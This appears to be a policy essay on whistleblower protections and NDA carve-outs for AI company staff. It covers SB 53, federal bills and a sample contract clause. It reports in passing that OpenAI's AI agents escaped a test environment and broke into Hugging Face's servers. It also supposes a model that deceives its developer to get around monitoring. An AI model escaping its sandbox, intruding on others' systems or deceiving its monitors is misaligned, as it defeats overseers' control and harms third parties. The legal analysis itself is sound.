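OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Part of the dispute concerns METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that none of the carve-outs above mentions. OpenAI brought METR in after a group of the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI revealed the incident in July, and METR published a detailed report on it in late August.

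OpenAI says the three breached its trust by violating clear policies on handling sensitive information. The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", it said in a statement reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not say publicly what information each person had mishandled. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), a blog digest of the first press reports, the company had earlier said they acted "outside established company procedures".

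The researchers replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, explaining each case separately. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation, and that he had tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still writing them. Korbak said separately that OpenAI had told him the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job.

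Balesni had been working with other companies on a joint commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case did not involve an outsider. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. She later opened a sensitive message by accident, which she says she reported within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

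The two accounts of Korbak's case are partly compatible, because OpenAI could have authorised him to talk to METR but limited what he could tell it. They would then disagree about whether those limits existed at the time and whether he knew of them. OpenAI calls the policies clear and established, while the letter describes rules that were changing from week to week. An outsider can't tell which account is right without seeing the policies and the messages.

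It is also not publicly known what confidentiality terms the three had signed, whether those terms had a carve-out, or whether OpenAI offered them an exit agreement. The company cited its policies as the reason for the dismissals and did not publicly accuse anyone of breaching a contract. The researchers do not mention their agreements in the letter. They criticised OpenAI by name within days of leaving, so they had presumably not accepted a non-disparagement clause. That fits with what the company promised in 2024.

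A carve-out like the federal one would probably not have helped any of the three. METR and rival AI companies are not government bodies, so OpenAI's promise about outside authorities does not cover sharing information with them, and neither would the anti-gag statement if it were copied into a private contract. The three also say they were doing assigned work, not whistleblowing, with outsiders whom OpenAI had chosen or whose involvement senior colleagues supported. Someone in that position needs a written rule on what may be shared with which partner. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for roughly that, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

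## Which legal rights could a carve-out in an AI contract refer to?

A carve-out can most safely refer to the right to report lawbreaking, which California gives to every employee in the state. Rights to report a danger that breaks no law are much patchier, and depend on where people work, what job they do and whether their employer has a federal contract. A statement copied from the federal model would not fill these gaps, because it only preserves rights that other laws create.

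### Reports of lawbreaking

Most companies that build the most capable AI models have their headquarters in California. The state's general whistleblower law, Labor Code § 1102.5, is therefore the most important existing protection for their staff, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. The law bars employers from punishing an employee for telling a government agency, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate about a violation of any federal, state or local law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation, but doesn't have to be right.

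Section 1102.5 does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The section forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that stops employees from reporting, but does not mention contracts. An NDA that every new employee signs is arguably a policy, but an agreement that a company negotiates with one departing researcher probably isn't.

In September 2025 California widened what AI staff can report as lawbreaking. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million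 in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

Under § 1102.5, any employee can report a breach of these duties, because it now violates state law. Suppose an accountant at OpenAI learns that the company skipped a test promised in its published plan. She can now report this to the state's Attorney General, whereas before 2026 she might have struggled to name a law that it broke.

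Few companies clearly had these duties at first. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. More developers may have crossed the computing threshold since.

### Reports of danger under SB 53

SB 53 also lets some employees report a danger that breaks no law. The Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines these "covered employees" as people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Members of a safety team should qualify, but it is unclear who else does. On a broad reading, anyone who works on information security qualifies, because one type of critical safety incident is a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes a loss of property. The Institute for Law & AI thinks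 the courts may have to decide who is covered.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the harm by doing one of the following:

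- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

This definition excludes some very serious dangers. It does not cover a model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives, however many people they might kill, or a model that a human hacker directs in attacks on hospitals.

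SB 53's main whistleblower section, § 1107.1 (reproduced by FindLaw), protects reports to the Attorney General, a "federal authority", a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. California did not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI warns that it may not include members of Congress. An AI company that copied the federal statement could therefore direct its staff to Congress when SB 53 may not protect reports made there. The Attorney General also has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, so a protected report to that office could have little effect.

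SB 53 bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making one of these reports, or from reporting lawbreaking under § 1102.5. The developer must also give covered employees clear notice of their rights. It can display the notice permanently in the workplace, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or send it to each covered employee every year and have them acknowledge it.

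Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries to the company's officers and directors. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone who reports sincerely on weak evidence may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if her identity comes out and the company punishes her.

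An employee who does qualify has a strong position in court. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The court can order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether it would frighten other employees. But the Institute for Law & AI puts the state's maximum fine for retaliation at only $10,000, compared with $1 million for other violations of SB 53.

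An earlier version of SB 53 covered contractors and unpaid advisers. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the removal of contractors among the final changes, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible for protection. The word "illusion" is fair for a contractor who wants to report a danger, but it understates what the law did for ordinary employees by making several kinds of corporate dishonesty about safety illegal.

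### Other states and the European Union

New York and Illinois have general whistleblower laws that already protect reports of danger, using roughly the federal standard of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Neither requires 50 casualties, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that New York's law can cover significant harm to a single person. New York also protects contractors. An employee there can report to a manager or to a public body, including Congress, but must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body.

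New York's legislators considered special protections for AI staff in the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, but dropped them. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the removal among the differences from California's law, SB 53. AI staff in New York therefore rely on the state's general law, which is broader than SB 53 in most respects.

In Illinois, by contrast, the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, which creates confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections for AI staff, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These obligations start on 1 January 2027, a year before the law's audit requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

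The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, including product safety and data protection. Each member state implements the directive through its own legislation, and no contract can waive the rights set out in it. The directive protects contractors, volunteers and job applicants who report, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. People may report to their company or to an authority, and in limited circumstances to the press.

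The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act, from 2 August 2026 under the original timetable. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so some dangers that are legal in the United States become reportable in Europe. An engineer in Paris who sees her company ignore such a risk can describe it as a breach of EU law, but a colleague in San Francisco probably can't rely on the directive against an American employer.

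### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley introduced the federal bill that would do most to close the gap on 15 May 2025, with sponsors from both parties. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect reports about two categories of conduct:

- **An AI security vulnerability** is a security lapse that could let a foreign government or someone else steal a company's AI technology, such as its model weights.
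- **An AI violation** is either a breach of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

The name of the second category, "AI violation", is misleading because a company could commit one without breaking any law. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) consider this protection for reports of danger the most important part of the bill. The protection covers reports made within the company or to appropriate government officials, but not to the media or watchdog groups.

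Under the bill, employees who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and seek relief in federal court. They could get their jobs back, with double back pay and compensatory damages, according to the National Whistleblower Center, which supports the bill. No contract could waive these rights or force employees into private arbitration first. Comparing the bill with SB 53, Gantt, a Harvard law student, pointed out that the bill is not limited to frontier developers or safety staff. It also covers former employees and contractors.

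The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no further action as of June 2026. Twenty-two groups urged the committee's chairman to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, so this is a supporter's assessment. Congress had not yet voted on the amendment when the paper was written in August.

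### Rival proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a much larger draft, *The Great American AI Act*, on 4 June 2026. Section 113 has remedies and a ban on waivers similar to those in Grassley's bill, but defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law.

However, section 113 also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under the whistleblower provisions for federal employees, which cover disclosures of substantial and specific dangers. A court could read this as giving AI staff the same right, or it could decide that provisions about civil servants give private employees no further rights. Anyone relying on the draft to report a danger that breaks no law would be taking a risk, which one clear sentence in the draft could remove.

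The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this could override the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. The draft would exempt laws of general applicability, so § 1102.5 should survive. California could argue that SB 53's whistleblower section should survive too, because it regulates how companies treat their staff rather than how they develop models.

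In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of the rules it would create, and that it would override state laws immediately and permanently. If Congress passed the bill on its own, AI staff could lose SB 53's protections with no replacement. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

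On 9 October 2026, Trahan also joined a separate bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The FTC's jurisdiction is wide enough to include the main AI developers, though Rep. Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) does not present the bill as an AI bill.

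### Retaliation bans, contract rules and notices

These laws combine three protections that are easy to confuse. A ban on retaliation gives employees a remedy if their employer punishes them for making a report. A contract rule stops employers from using confidentiality agreements to prevent reports. A notice duty requires employers to tell employees about their rights.

An employee may have one of these protections without the others. If a law only bans retaliation, a company that cannot fire her might still threaten to sue her for breaking her NDA after she leaves. If a law only voids the NDA, the company may be free to fire her. A notice neither bans retaliation nor voids the NDA, but without one she may never learn that the law protects her.

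| Law or bill | Bans retaliation | Limits contrary contracts | Requires notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal anti-gag rule, for government staff | No, but other provisions do | Yes, since 2021 | Yes, in the agreement itself |
| California § 1102.5 | Yes | Only rules, regulations and policies | Workplace notice, under a related section |
| California SB 53 | Yes, for covered employees | Yes, it bans the contract | Yes, displayed or sent every year |
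| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes | Yes, rights cannot be waived | Information on how to report |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes | Yes, it voids waivers | No |
| Great American AI Act, § 113 (draft) | Yes | Yes, it voids waivers | No |

None of the AI laws or bills in the table requires a notice in the confidentiality agreement itself. SB 53's yearly notice may still work better than a paragraph in a contract, judging by the effect of reminders about noncompetes. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticised SB 53 overall but praised it for recognising that employees need such reminders.

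Voiding a contract term is also weaker than banning it. Under Grassley's bill, a company could keep an overbroad NDA in its templates and lose only the ability to enforce it against a whistleblower. Sayidali and colleagues argue that voiding the term does little to help a researcher who is deciding whether to speak. They cite a March 2026 Government Accountability Office report, which found that sweeping NDAs discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. They want Congress to copy the SEC's Rule 21F-17 and ban such agreements.

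The bill's waiver clause probably settles the problem of NDAs, though less clearly than Bullock and Arnold think. The clause protects the "rights and remedies" in the bill, which are rights against retaliation during or after employment. A company could claim that suing a former employee for breach of contract is not such retaliation. A sentence stating that no agreement may prohibit a protected report would answer that claim.

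### Testing the laws on one engineer

Suppose an engineer at a large AI developer works on making models run faster. She sees internal test results showing that a new model, with a little manipulation, is very effective at helping someone make a biological weapon. The company plans to release it anyway. The company has not lied about the model and has followed its published safety plan, and she knows of no law that the release would break.

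Her legal protection in California is weak. Section 1102.5 does not protect a report about danger alone, and she is probably not a covered employee under SB 53. A colleague on the safety team could take the same test results to the Attorney General with full protection, so it may be best for her to make sure that colleague has seen them. She should also check the company's public statements, because if one reasonably looks false, she has a violation to report.

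| Law or bill | Could she report the danger? | To whom? | With what protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California § 1102.5 | No, unless she reasonably suspects a violation | Nobody, for the danger alone | None |
| California SB 53 | Probably not | A covered colleague could tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager | None for her |
| Federal contractor law, if it covers her employer | Probably | Congress, an inspector general, contract officials, law enforcement, or company investigators | Complaint to the inspector general, then a lawsuit |
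| New York or Illinois general law, if she works there | Yes | A manager or a government body | A claim for retaliation |
| EU directive, if she works there | Yes, if ignoring the danger breaches EU law | The company, an authority, or sometimes the press | Ban on retaliation and no waiver |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes | Congress, the Justice Department, other appropriate officials, or a manager | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
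| Great American AI Act (draft) | Arguably | Congress, the Attorney General, regulators, or a manager | Similar to Grassley's bill |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | No | Nobody | None |

The federal contractor law, 41 U.S.C. § 4712, could help her if her employer counts as a contractor, because its wording does not require the danger to involve the government contract. A court might still require some connection.

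She could also argue in state court that firing her violated public policy. Judges in most states allow such claims in some form, but she could not predict the result before she reported. She would be safer describing the danger than handing over the test results. Even if the law protected her job, it might not protect her for disclosing the results, because federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies only to suspected violations of law.

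OpenAI's own policy on reports to the California Attorney General is not limited to safety staff. A carve-out that referred only to rights under existing law would therefore give other OpenAI employees a weaker promise than the policy does.

### Should danger be enough?

The main argument for protecting reports of dangers that break no law is that the law lags behind the technology. Bullock and Arnold compare AI with the file-sharing service Napster, which started in 1999, when it was unclear whether its practices were legal. By the time the courts had ruled, new services had appeared, and the Supreme Court took up whether those were legal in 2005. If an engineer has to name a statute before she can safely warn anyone, the harm may happen before she can speak.

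Sayidali and colleagues apply this to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the incident and warned the government. Gantt gives the less dramatic example of chatbots that can lead users into emotional dependence and contribute to psychotic episodes. This would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under California law, but it could well be a substantial and specific danger to public health.

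The burden on companies is also low, because they only have to refrain from punishing people who report to suitable recipients. They need no licence and can release their products as before.

The objection is that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague for either side to know what the law requires. AI researchers disagree about which risks are real, and a company could face a lawsuit because a judge thought it had not responded "appropriately" to a danger that its own experts considered remote. An employee with a grievance could present an ordinary disagreement about a product as a threat to the public. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let companies obtain rivals' secrets by hiring their staff, and could spread dangerous information.

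Supporters answer that federal employees have had this standard for decades, and that courts have not made them wait for a catastrophe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court interpreted the phrase by looking at how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Those factors are easier to apply to a failing bridge or a shortage of police officers than to a model that might escape human control in two years. Bullock and Arnold accept that Grassley's bill would probably not protect reports about highly speculative future harms.

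So the standard is vague, and this mostly hurts employees. A company that is unsure whether a report qualifies can avoid liability by not retaliating, but an unsure employee has to risk her job to find out.

California's numerical threshold doesn't solve this. An engineer cannot calculate whether a flaw would injure 49 people or 51, or whether the injuries would come from a "single incident". Bullock and Arnold imagine a model that could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage by attacking critical infrastructure. That is far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold, so even a member of the safety team could not report the danger under the law unless the model also threatened more than 50 people.

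The concern about secrets is easier to address, by limiting who may receive a report. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that Congress could limit protection to reports of danger made to a designated government office or hotline that can handle sensitive information securely. This would keep trade secrets away from competitors and the press while letting the engineer warn somebody. But it would protect the public only if the office had the expertise to understand her warning and the power to act on it.

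## What should an AI carve-out say, and what are the objections to it?

An AI carve-out should directly permit people to report lawbreaking or serious danger to named public authorities without telling the company first. Copying the federal statement would achieve much less, because that statement only preserves rights that other laws create, and many AI staff have no such right to report a danger that breaks no law. A private employer can partly fill that gap itself, because people who sign its NDA make their promise to the employer, which can release them from as much of it as it likes.

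Permission also reduces the risk of a trade secrets claim. Federal trade secret law penalises disclosure without the owner's consent, so a company that had agreed in advance to a certain kind of report would struggle to sue over such a report. But it can consent only for its own secrets, so it can't waive a customer's rights or let anyone disclose classified information.

### Adapting the federal statement

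Most parts of the statement in section 115 of U.S. Congress' *112th Congress Public Law 199*, the official text of the WPEA, need some change before they would work in a private contract:

| Federal statement | Private AI contract |
|---|---|
| The agreement does not alter existing rights and duties | Replace with direct permission to report |
| Rights under an "existing statute or Executive order" | Refer to the law at the time of the report |
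| Classified information | Keep for staff with clearances, and add a short list of material that needs special handling |
| Communications to Congress | Keep |
| Reports to an inspector general | Replace with named regulators and law enforcement bodies |
| Lawbreaking, mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority, danger to the public | Keep lawbreaking and danger |
| Any other whistleblower protection | Keep as a fallback |
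| Outside law controls | Keep, but only where it gives the signer more protection |

The same section has a precedent for direct permission. For people who do intelligence work but are not government employees, Congress required NDAs to make clear that they do not bar certain reports to Congress and authorised officials.

Mismanagement and waste matter in government because officials spend public money. A developer that wastes its investors' money mostly harms the investors, who have securities law to protect them. Waste on a government contract does involve public money, but the contractor laws already cover it.

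The word "existing" could become a problem, because Congress may soon change which reports the law protects. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes new duties on catastrophic risk in the draft Great American AI Act. If the bill became law, staff could report violations of those duties, but some violations they can now report under state law might no longer count. Permission written into the contract would still apply after both changes.

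The federal statement's last sentence makes the "sanctions, and liabilities" in certain laws part of the agreement. This does little harm in a government form, since the government enforces those laws anyway. In a private contract, it might let a company sue an employee for breach of contract for violating one of them. The private version should therefore incorporate only those laws' protections.

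Classified information is the hardest part to adapt. Government officials classify documents under the president's rules, but a company would write its own list of what counts as secret. That list should be short and closed. An open-ended category such as "security-sensitive information" would repeat the problem with "classifiable" in the 1980s, because an engineer could not tell whether the company would later claim that her report had contained such information.

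Congress also allowed some reports of classified information. In section 112 of the WPEA, it required agencies to tell employees how they can lawfully make such reports to the OSC, an inspector general, Congress or a designated official. A developer could give its staff similar instructions for reports that involve model weights or details of dangerous capabilities.

### An illustrative clause

A developer in California could start from a clause like the sample below, which a lawyer would need to adapt to the company and jurisdiction.

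> **Reports to public authorities**
>
> 1. Nothing in this or any other Company agreement or policy prevents you from telling a public authority about anything you reasonably believe shows (a) a violation of law or (b) a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security from the Company's AI systems. You do not need proof.
> 2. "Public authority" means Congress, its members and committees, and any federal, state or local agency or law enforcement body. Examples are the SEC, the California Attorney General, the California Office of Emergency Services, and the inspector general of any agency that buys from the Company.
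> 3. You do not need permission to report, and you do not have to tell the Company before or after you do. You may keep any award.
> 4. You may give the authority, and your own lawyer, the confidential information needed to understand your report. You may not send model weights, or working instructions for a weapon or cyberattack, but you may instead tell them what these are and where the Company keeps them.
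> 5. The Company will not sue, dismiss or otherwise punish you for such a report, including by cancelling your equity or keeping you out of a share sale.
> 6. Any promise not to criticise the Company does not apply to such a report, or to a public statement about safety that reveals no confidential information.
> 7. If a law gives you more protection than this clause, that law controls. Laws on classified information still apply.

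The clause names several recipients because AI companies have no inspector general, and an engineer may not know which office handles her problem. Its general wording covers authorities not listed as examples. The Institute for Law & AI favours a single reporting office, and in 2025 it suggested that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security could house it. If Congress creates such an office, the clause should list it first. A developer with staff in London would need to add British authorities.

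For subject matter, the clause uses the federal employees' standard of "substantial and specific danger" and leaves out California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. It also covers national security, as Senator Grassley's AI bill does. The clause includes a sentence about proof because many federal employees told the MSPB that doubts about their evidence would affect whether they reported.

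A company might reasonably want to hear about a danger first, since it can usually fix its own model faster than a regulator could. The clause doesn't discourage internal reports. But a duty to notify the company would identify the whistleblower before anyone had investigated, which was one of the complaints about OpenAI's agreements that Nicodemus reported. The law also doesn't always give companies time to deal with a problem privately. Under SB 53, a developer that discovers a critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an authority within 24 hours.

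Item 4 keeps the most dangerous material out of an ordinary email to a government office. A regulator can usually understand a report without the weights, and can demand them later if it has the power. But the engineer can't send her most convincing evidence. If a model has produced a working recipe for a pathogen, she can describe the recipe and the test, but the regulator has to either trust her description or ask the company for the file, which would alert the company.

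The promise about equity is needed because staff at AI start-ups often hold much of their wealth in shares that they can sell only when the company arranges a sale, which puts them under unusual pressure. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to name equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation. Item 5 does this by contract, and it also covers cases where the company lets someone keep their shares but excludes that person from the next sale.

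Item 6 frees people to criticise the company's safety work, but not to reveal confidential facts.

The clause belongs in the agreement itself. In an article on technology companies' NDAs, Fortune (2023) reported that the payments company Block pointed to its code of conduct, which lets all employees communicate with government agencies. Legal experts said the employment contract should contain the exception too. A developer would still need the separate trade secrets notice, because item 4 doesn't mention the federal immunity.

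A company can release people who signed earlier versions from part of their promise without asking them to sign anything, but it needs to tell them. One short model is the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Non-Disclosure Agreement*, a web page that asks employees to read the federal statement as if it were part of any NDA they have signed. A web page reaches only people who visit it, so a developer should write to everyone who signed, including former staff and contractors, and state plainly that it has given up its right to enforce the old restriction.

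### Three reports

**To the state attorney general, about a concealed incident.** Suppose an engineer who is not on the safety team learns that a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring during ordinary use. California law counts this as a critical safety incident if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The company has known for 40 days but has not told the state's Office of Emergency Services, which it had to do within 15 days.

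The clause clearly permits her report, because the Attorney General is a listed recipient and she reasonably believes that the company broke the law. It also lets her attach the incident log. California's general whistleblower law protects her from retaliation too. If the company is a large developer, the Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. Her belief can still have been reasonable even if the deception didn't increase the risk enough to count.

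She might do well to also report to the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 exempts incident reports to that office from California's public records law, along with reports that "covered employees" make under the whistleblower chapter. She probably isn't a covered employee, so her letter to the Attorney General may need another exemption to stay private. But the Office of Emergency Services only has to review developers' reports, and can choose whether to review one from a member of the public. Sending the report to both offices deals with both problems.

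**To an outside evaluator.** Suppose the company has hired a nonprofit to investigate the incident, and the engineer thinks the investigators have not seen the most important log. The clause doesn't let her send it to them, because a nonprofit is not a public authority. Unless the company has authorised her to share logs with the evaluator, she risks her job by doing so, although the clause lets her send the same log to the Attorney General.

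Evaluators may understand the log much better than a state lawyer would, which is a good reason to add them to the list. But they are private organisations, often with several AI companies as clients, and their duties of secrecy come from their own contracts. A written scope for each evaluation would be better. It could let staff answer any question within the scope, name someone who must settle doubtful cases within a day or two, and protect staff who make an honest mistake. The dispute over Tomek Korbak's communications with METR, reported by ABC News, shows why staff need such a document before the work starts.

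The evaluator's own people also need the carve-out. Sayidali and colleagues point out that companies control testers' access to models and can revoke it after an inconvenient finding, and that the pending federal bills leave out unpaid testers. If the access terms included the clause, a tester who found a serious danger could report it to the government. Item 5 would need an added promise that the company won't revoke access in response.

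The clause does not permit the engineer to give the log to a newspaper. To do that, she would need a right under another law, such as the European rules on imminent danger. She could still tell a reporter that she thinks the company handles incidents badly, because item 6 protects criticism that reveals nothing confidential.

Some whistleblowers would find this limit unsatisfactory, especially if the authorities had ignored them. The limit exists because nobody can take back a published secret, and a reporter has no duty to consider how an attacker might use it. A bolder company could permit disclosure to the press after an authority had failed to respond to an urgent danger within a fixed time. But the employee would have to judge both the urgency and the response, and could lose the company's protection if she judged wrongly.

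### Objections

Companies' most serious worry is leaks. Bullock and Arnold, who support whistleblower protection, accept that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to competitors. The clause permits reports only to public authorities and the employee's lawyer, so it wouldn't protect an employee who did that. California also requires the Attorney General to "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing reports on to other parts of government.

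An incident log could still reveal valuable training methods, even without the weights. Congress is the least secure recipient because the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate. A company could ask staff to send sensitive attachments only to committees with secure facilities, as long as it did not make this a condition of protection. But a developer could eliminate the risk only by forbidding reports altogether, which would break several existing laws.

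A stronger objection is that the clause could give employees false assurance. PEER (2026) warned OPM that whistleblower protections for federal employees are narrower than they might appear, and Winshell reported similar criticism of SB 53. An agency that accepts reports may not be able to help an employee who suffers retaliation. GAO compared four federal agencies in March 2026 and listed only one, OSHA, as both investigating retaliation and providing relief for it. The Federal Trade Commission offers confidentiality but does neither. An engineer who relied on the clause to report a deceptive product to the Commission could lose her job, and the Commission would not get it back for her.

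The clause partly answers this objection because it includes the company's own promises. If the company fired her for the report, she could sue for breach of contract. But she would probably have to prove why it fired her, without the help SB 53 gives covered employees with the burden of proof. An arbitration clause could also keep her case out of court. An honest notice would explain which reports the law protects and which only the company's promise protects.

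Other critics think a carve-out would make a bad NDA look respectable. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, said in a lecture in November 2026 that the technology industry had "learned to buy silence by contract". According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), she urged the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to ban NDAs, including those people have already signed. His own plan would free victims of crime and workplace harassment to speak to anyone. An engineer worried about a dangerous model would usually be neither. (Meta disputes Wynn-Williams's book and her legal case.)

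She is right that an exception for official reports leaves most of the silence in place. But a complete ban on NDAs would go too far for AI developers. The law treats information as a trade secret only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and NDAs are one of the main ways to do that. Without them, a developer could find it harder to stop a departing researcher from taking its methods to a competitor.

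A narrower definition of confidential information would deal with the problem better. The National Whistleblower Center (2026) argued that OPM has no legal authority to create a catch-all category of confidential government information. A private employer can create one without statutory authority, so a developer that wants a fair NDA has to limit the definition itself. The definition could list weights, source code, training methods, unreleased products, security details and customer data, and exclude working conditions and anything already public. The carve-out would then be a safeguard for cases where even a reasonable definition covers evidence of danger.

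One objection is that nobody reads boilerplate. This is largely true when people sign, but it matters less once someone has found a problem. If she shows the agreement to a lawyer, the lawyer will read the clause and can tell her clearly whether she may report the problem. She can also rely on the clause in court even if she hadn't read it before. The Institute for Law & AI quotes the advice that reporting systems should be "universally known and psychologically easy to use", and a paragraph deep in a contract doesn't meet that standard. To encourage reports from people who never consult a lawyer, the company would have to repeat the text in yearly reminders and exit papers.

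Finally, the clause may seem redundant. *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide from the AI policy group Encode AI, tells readers that NDAs can't stop them from reporting unlawful activity to the government. It also cites *McLaren Macomb*, in which the National Labor Relations Board ruled that a hospital had broken labour law by offering severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. GAO reports that some agencies have warned organisations that NDAs restricting reports to the government are unenforceable.

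The objection that the clause only repeats existing law is mostly right for reports of lawbreaking. But for dangers that break no law, the clause gives many staff permission they would otherwise lack. *McLaren Macomb* is about employees' right to discuss their working conditions, and the labour law behind it excludes most managers and supervisors. Even where the clause repeats existing law, it can save people from working out that law themselves. Encode advises readers to see a lawyer before any disclosure that might conflict with an agreement they have signed. That is sensible, but some people will give up at that point, and a clear clause would let more of them get an answer without seeing a lawyer.

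### Lessons from the federal failures

Good wording would not be enough, because federal agencies had the exact text from Congress and still left it out of their nondisclosure agreements. A developer, or a legislature writing rules for developers, would also need to address the causes of such omissions.

An AI carve-out should first define the documents it covers by what they do. ATF, the federal firearms agency, advises managers to add the statement to any form, policy, agreement, email or other communication that includes a nondisclosure provision. That is a better starting point than the federal contractor clause, *Prohibition on Requiring Certain Internal Confidentiality Agreements or Statements*, which covers only documents that employees or subcontractors have to sign and exempts agreements that arise out of civil litigation. A company could settle a whistleblower's lawsuit on terms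 that the clause doesn't cover. An AI rule should cover settlements, along with exit papers, equity plans, consulting contracts and testers' access terms.

It should also define which employers it covers. Otherwise it could leave a gap like the one for government corporations, which Grassley would close with a single insertion in the U.S. Code. An AI law that named only the company that trains a model could miss a subsidiary that employs the company's researchers.

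Next, the developer needs an inventory of those documents and one person responsible for it. When the NSA's inspector general recommended identifying a responsible party, the agency replied that its chief of staff would hold the chiefs of staff of its directorates accountable. The inspector general accepted this, but this arrangement spreads the work across many offices, which is how the NSA lost track of its NDAs. A developer should name one officer with authority to block any document that lacks the clause, preferably not the lawyer who would sue a former employee for breach.

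The officer would also keep the list of authorities and laws up to date. CSOSA's *Whistleblower Protection*, a web page from the agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., lists the controlling laws as of 14 March 2013, the same date as the Energy Department's list. If the company reviewed its list yearly and posted the review date on its page, readers could easily spot this kind of neglect.

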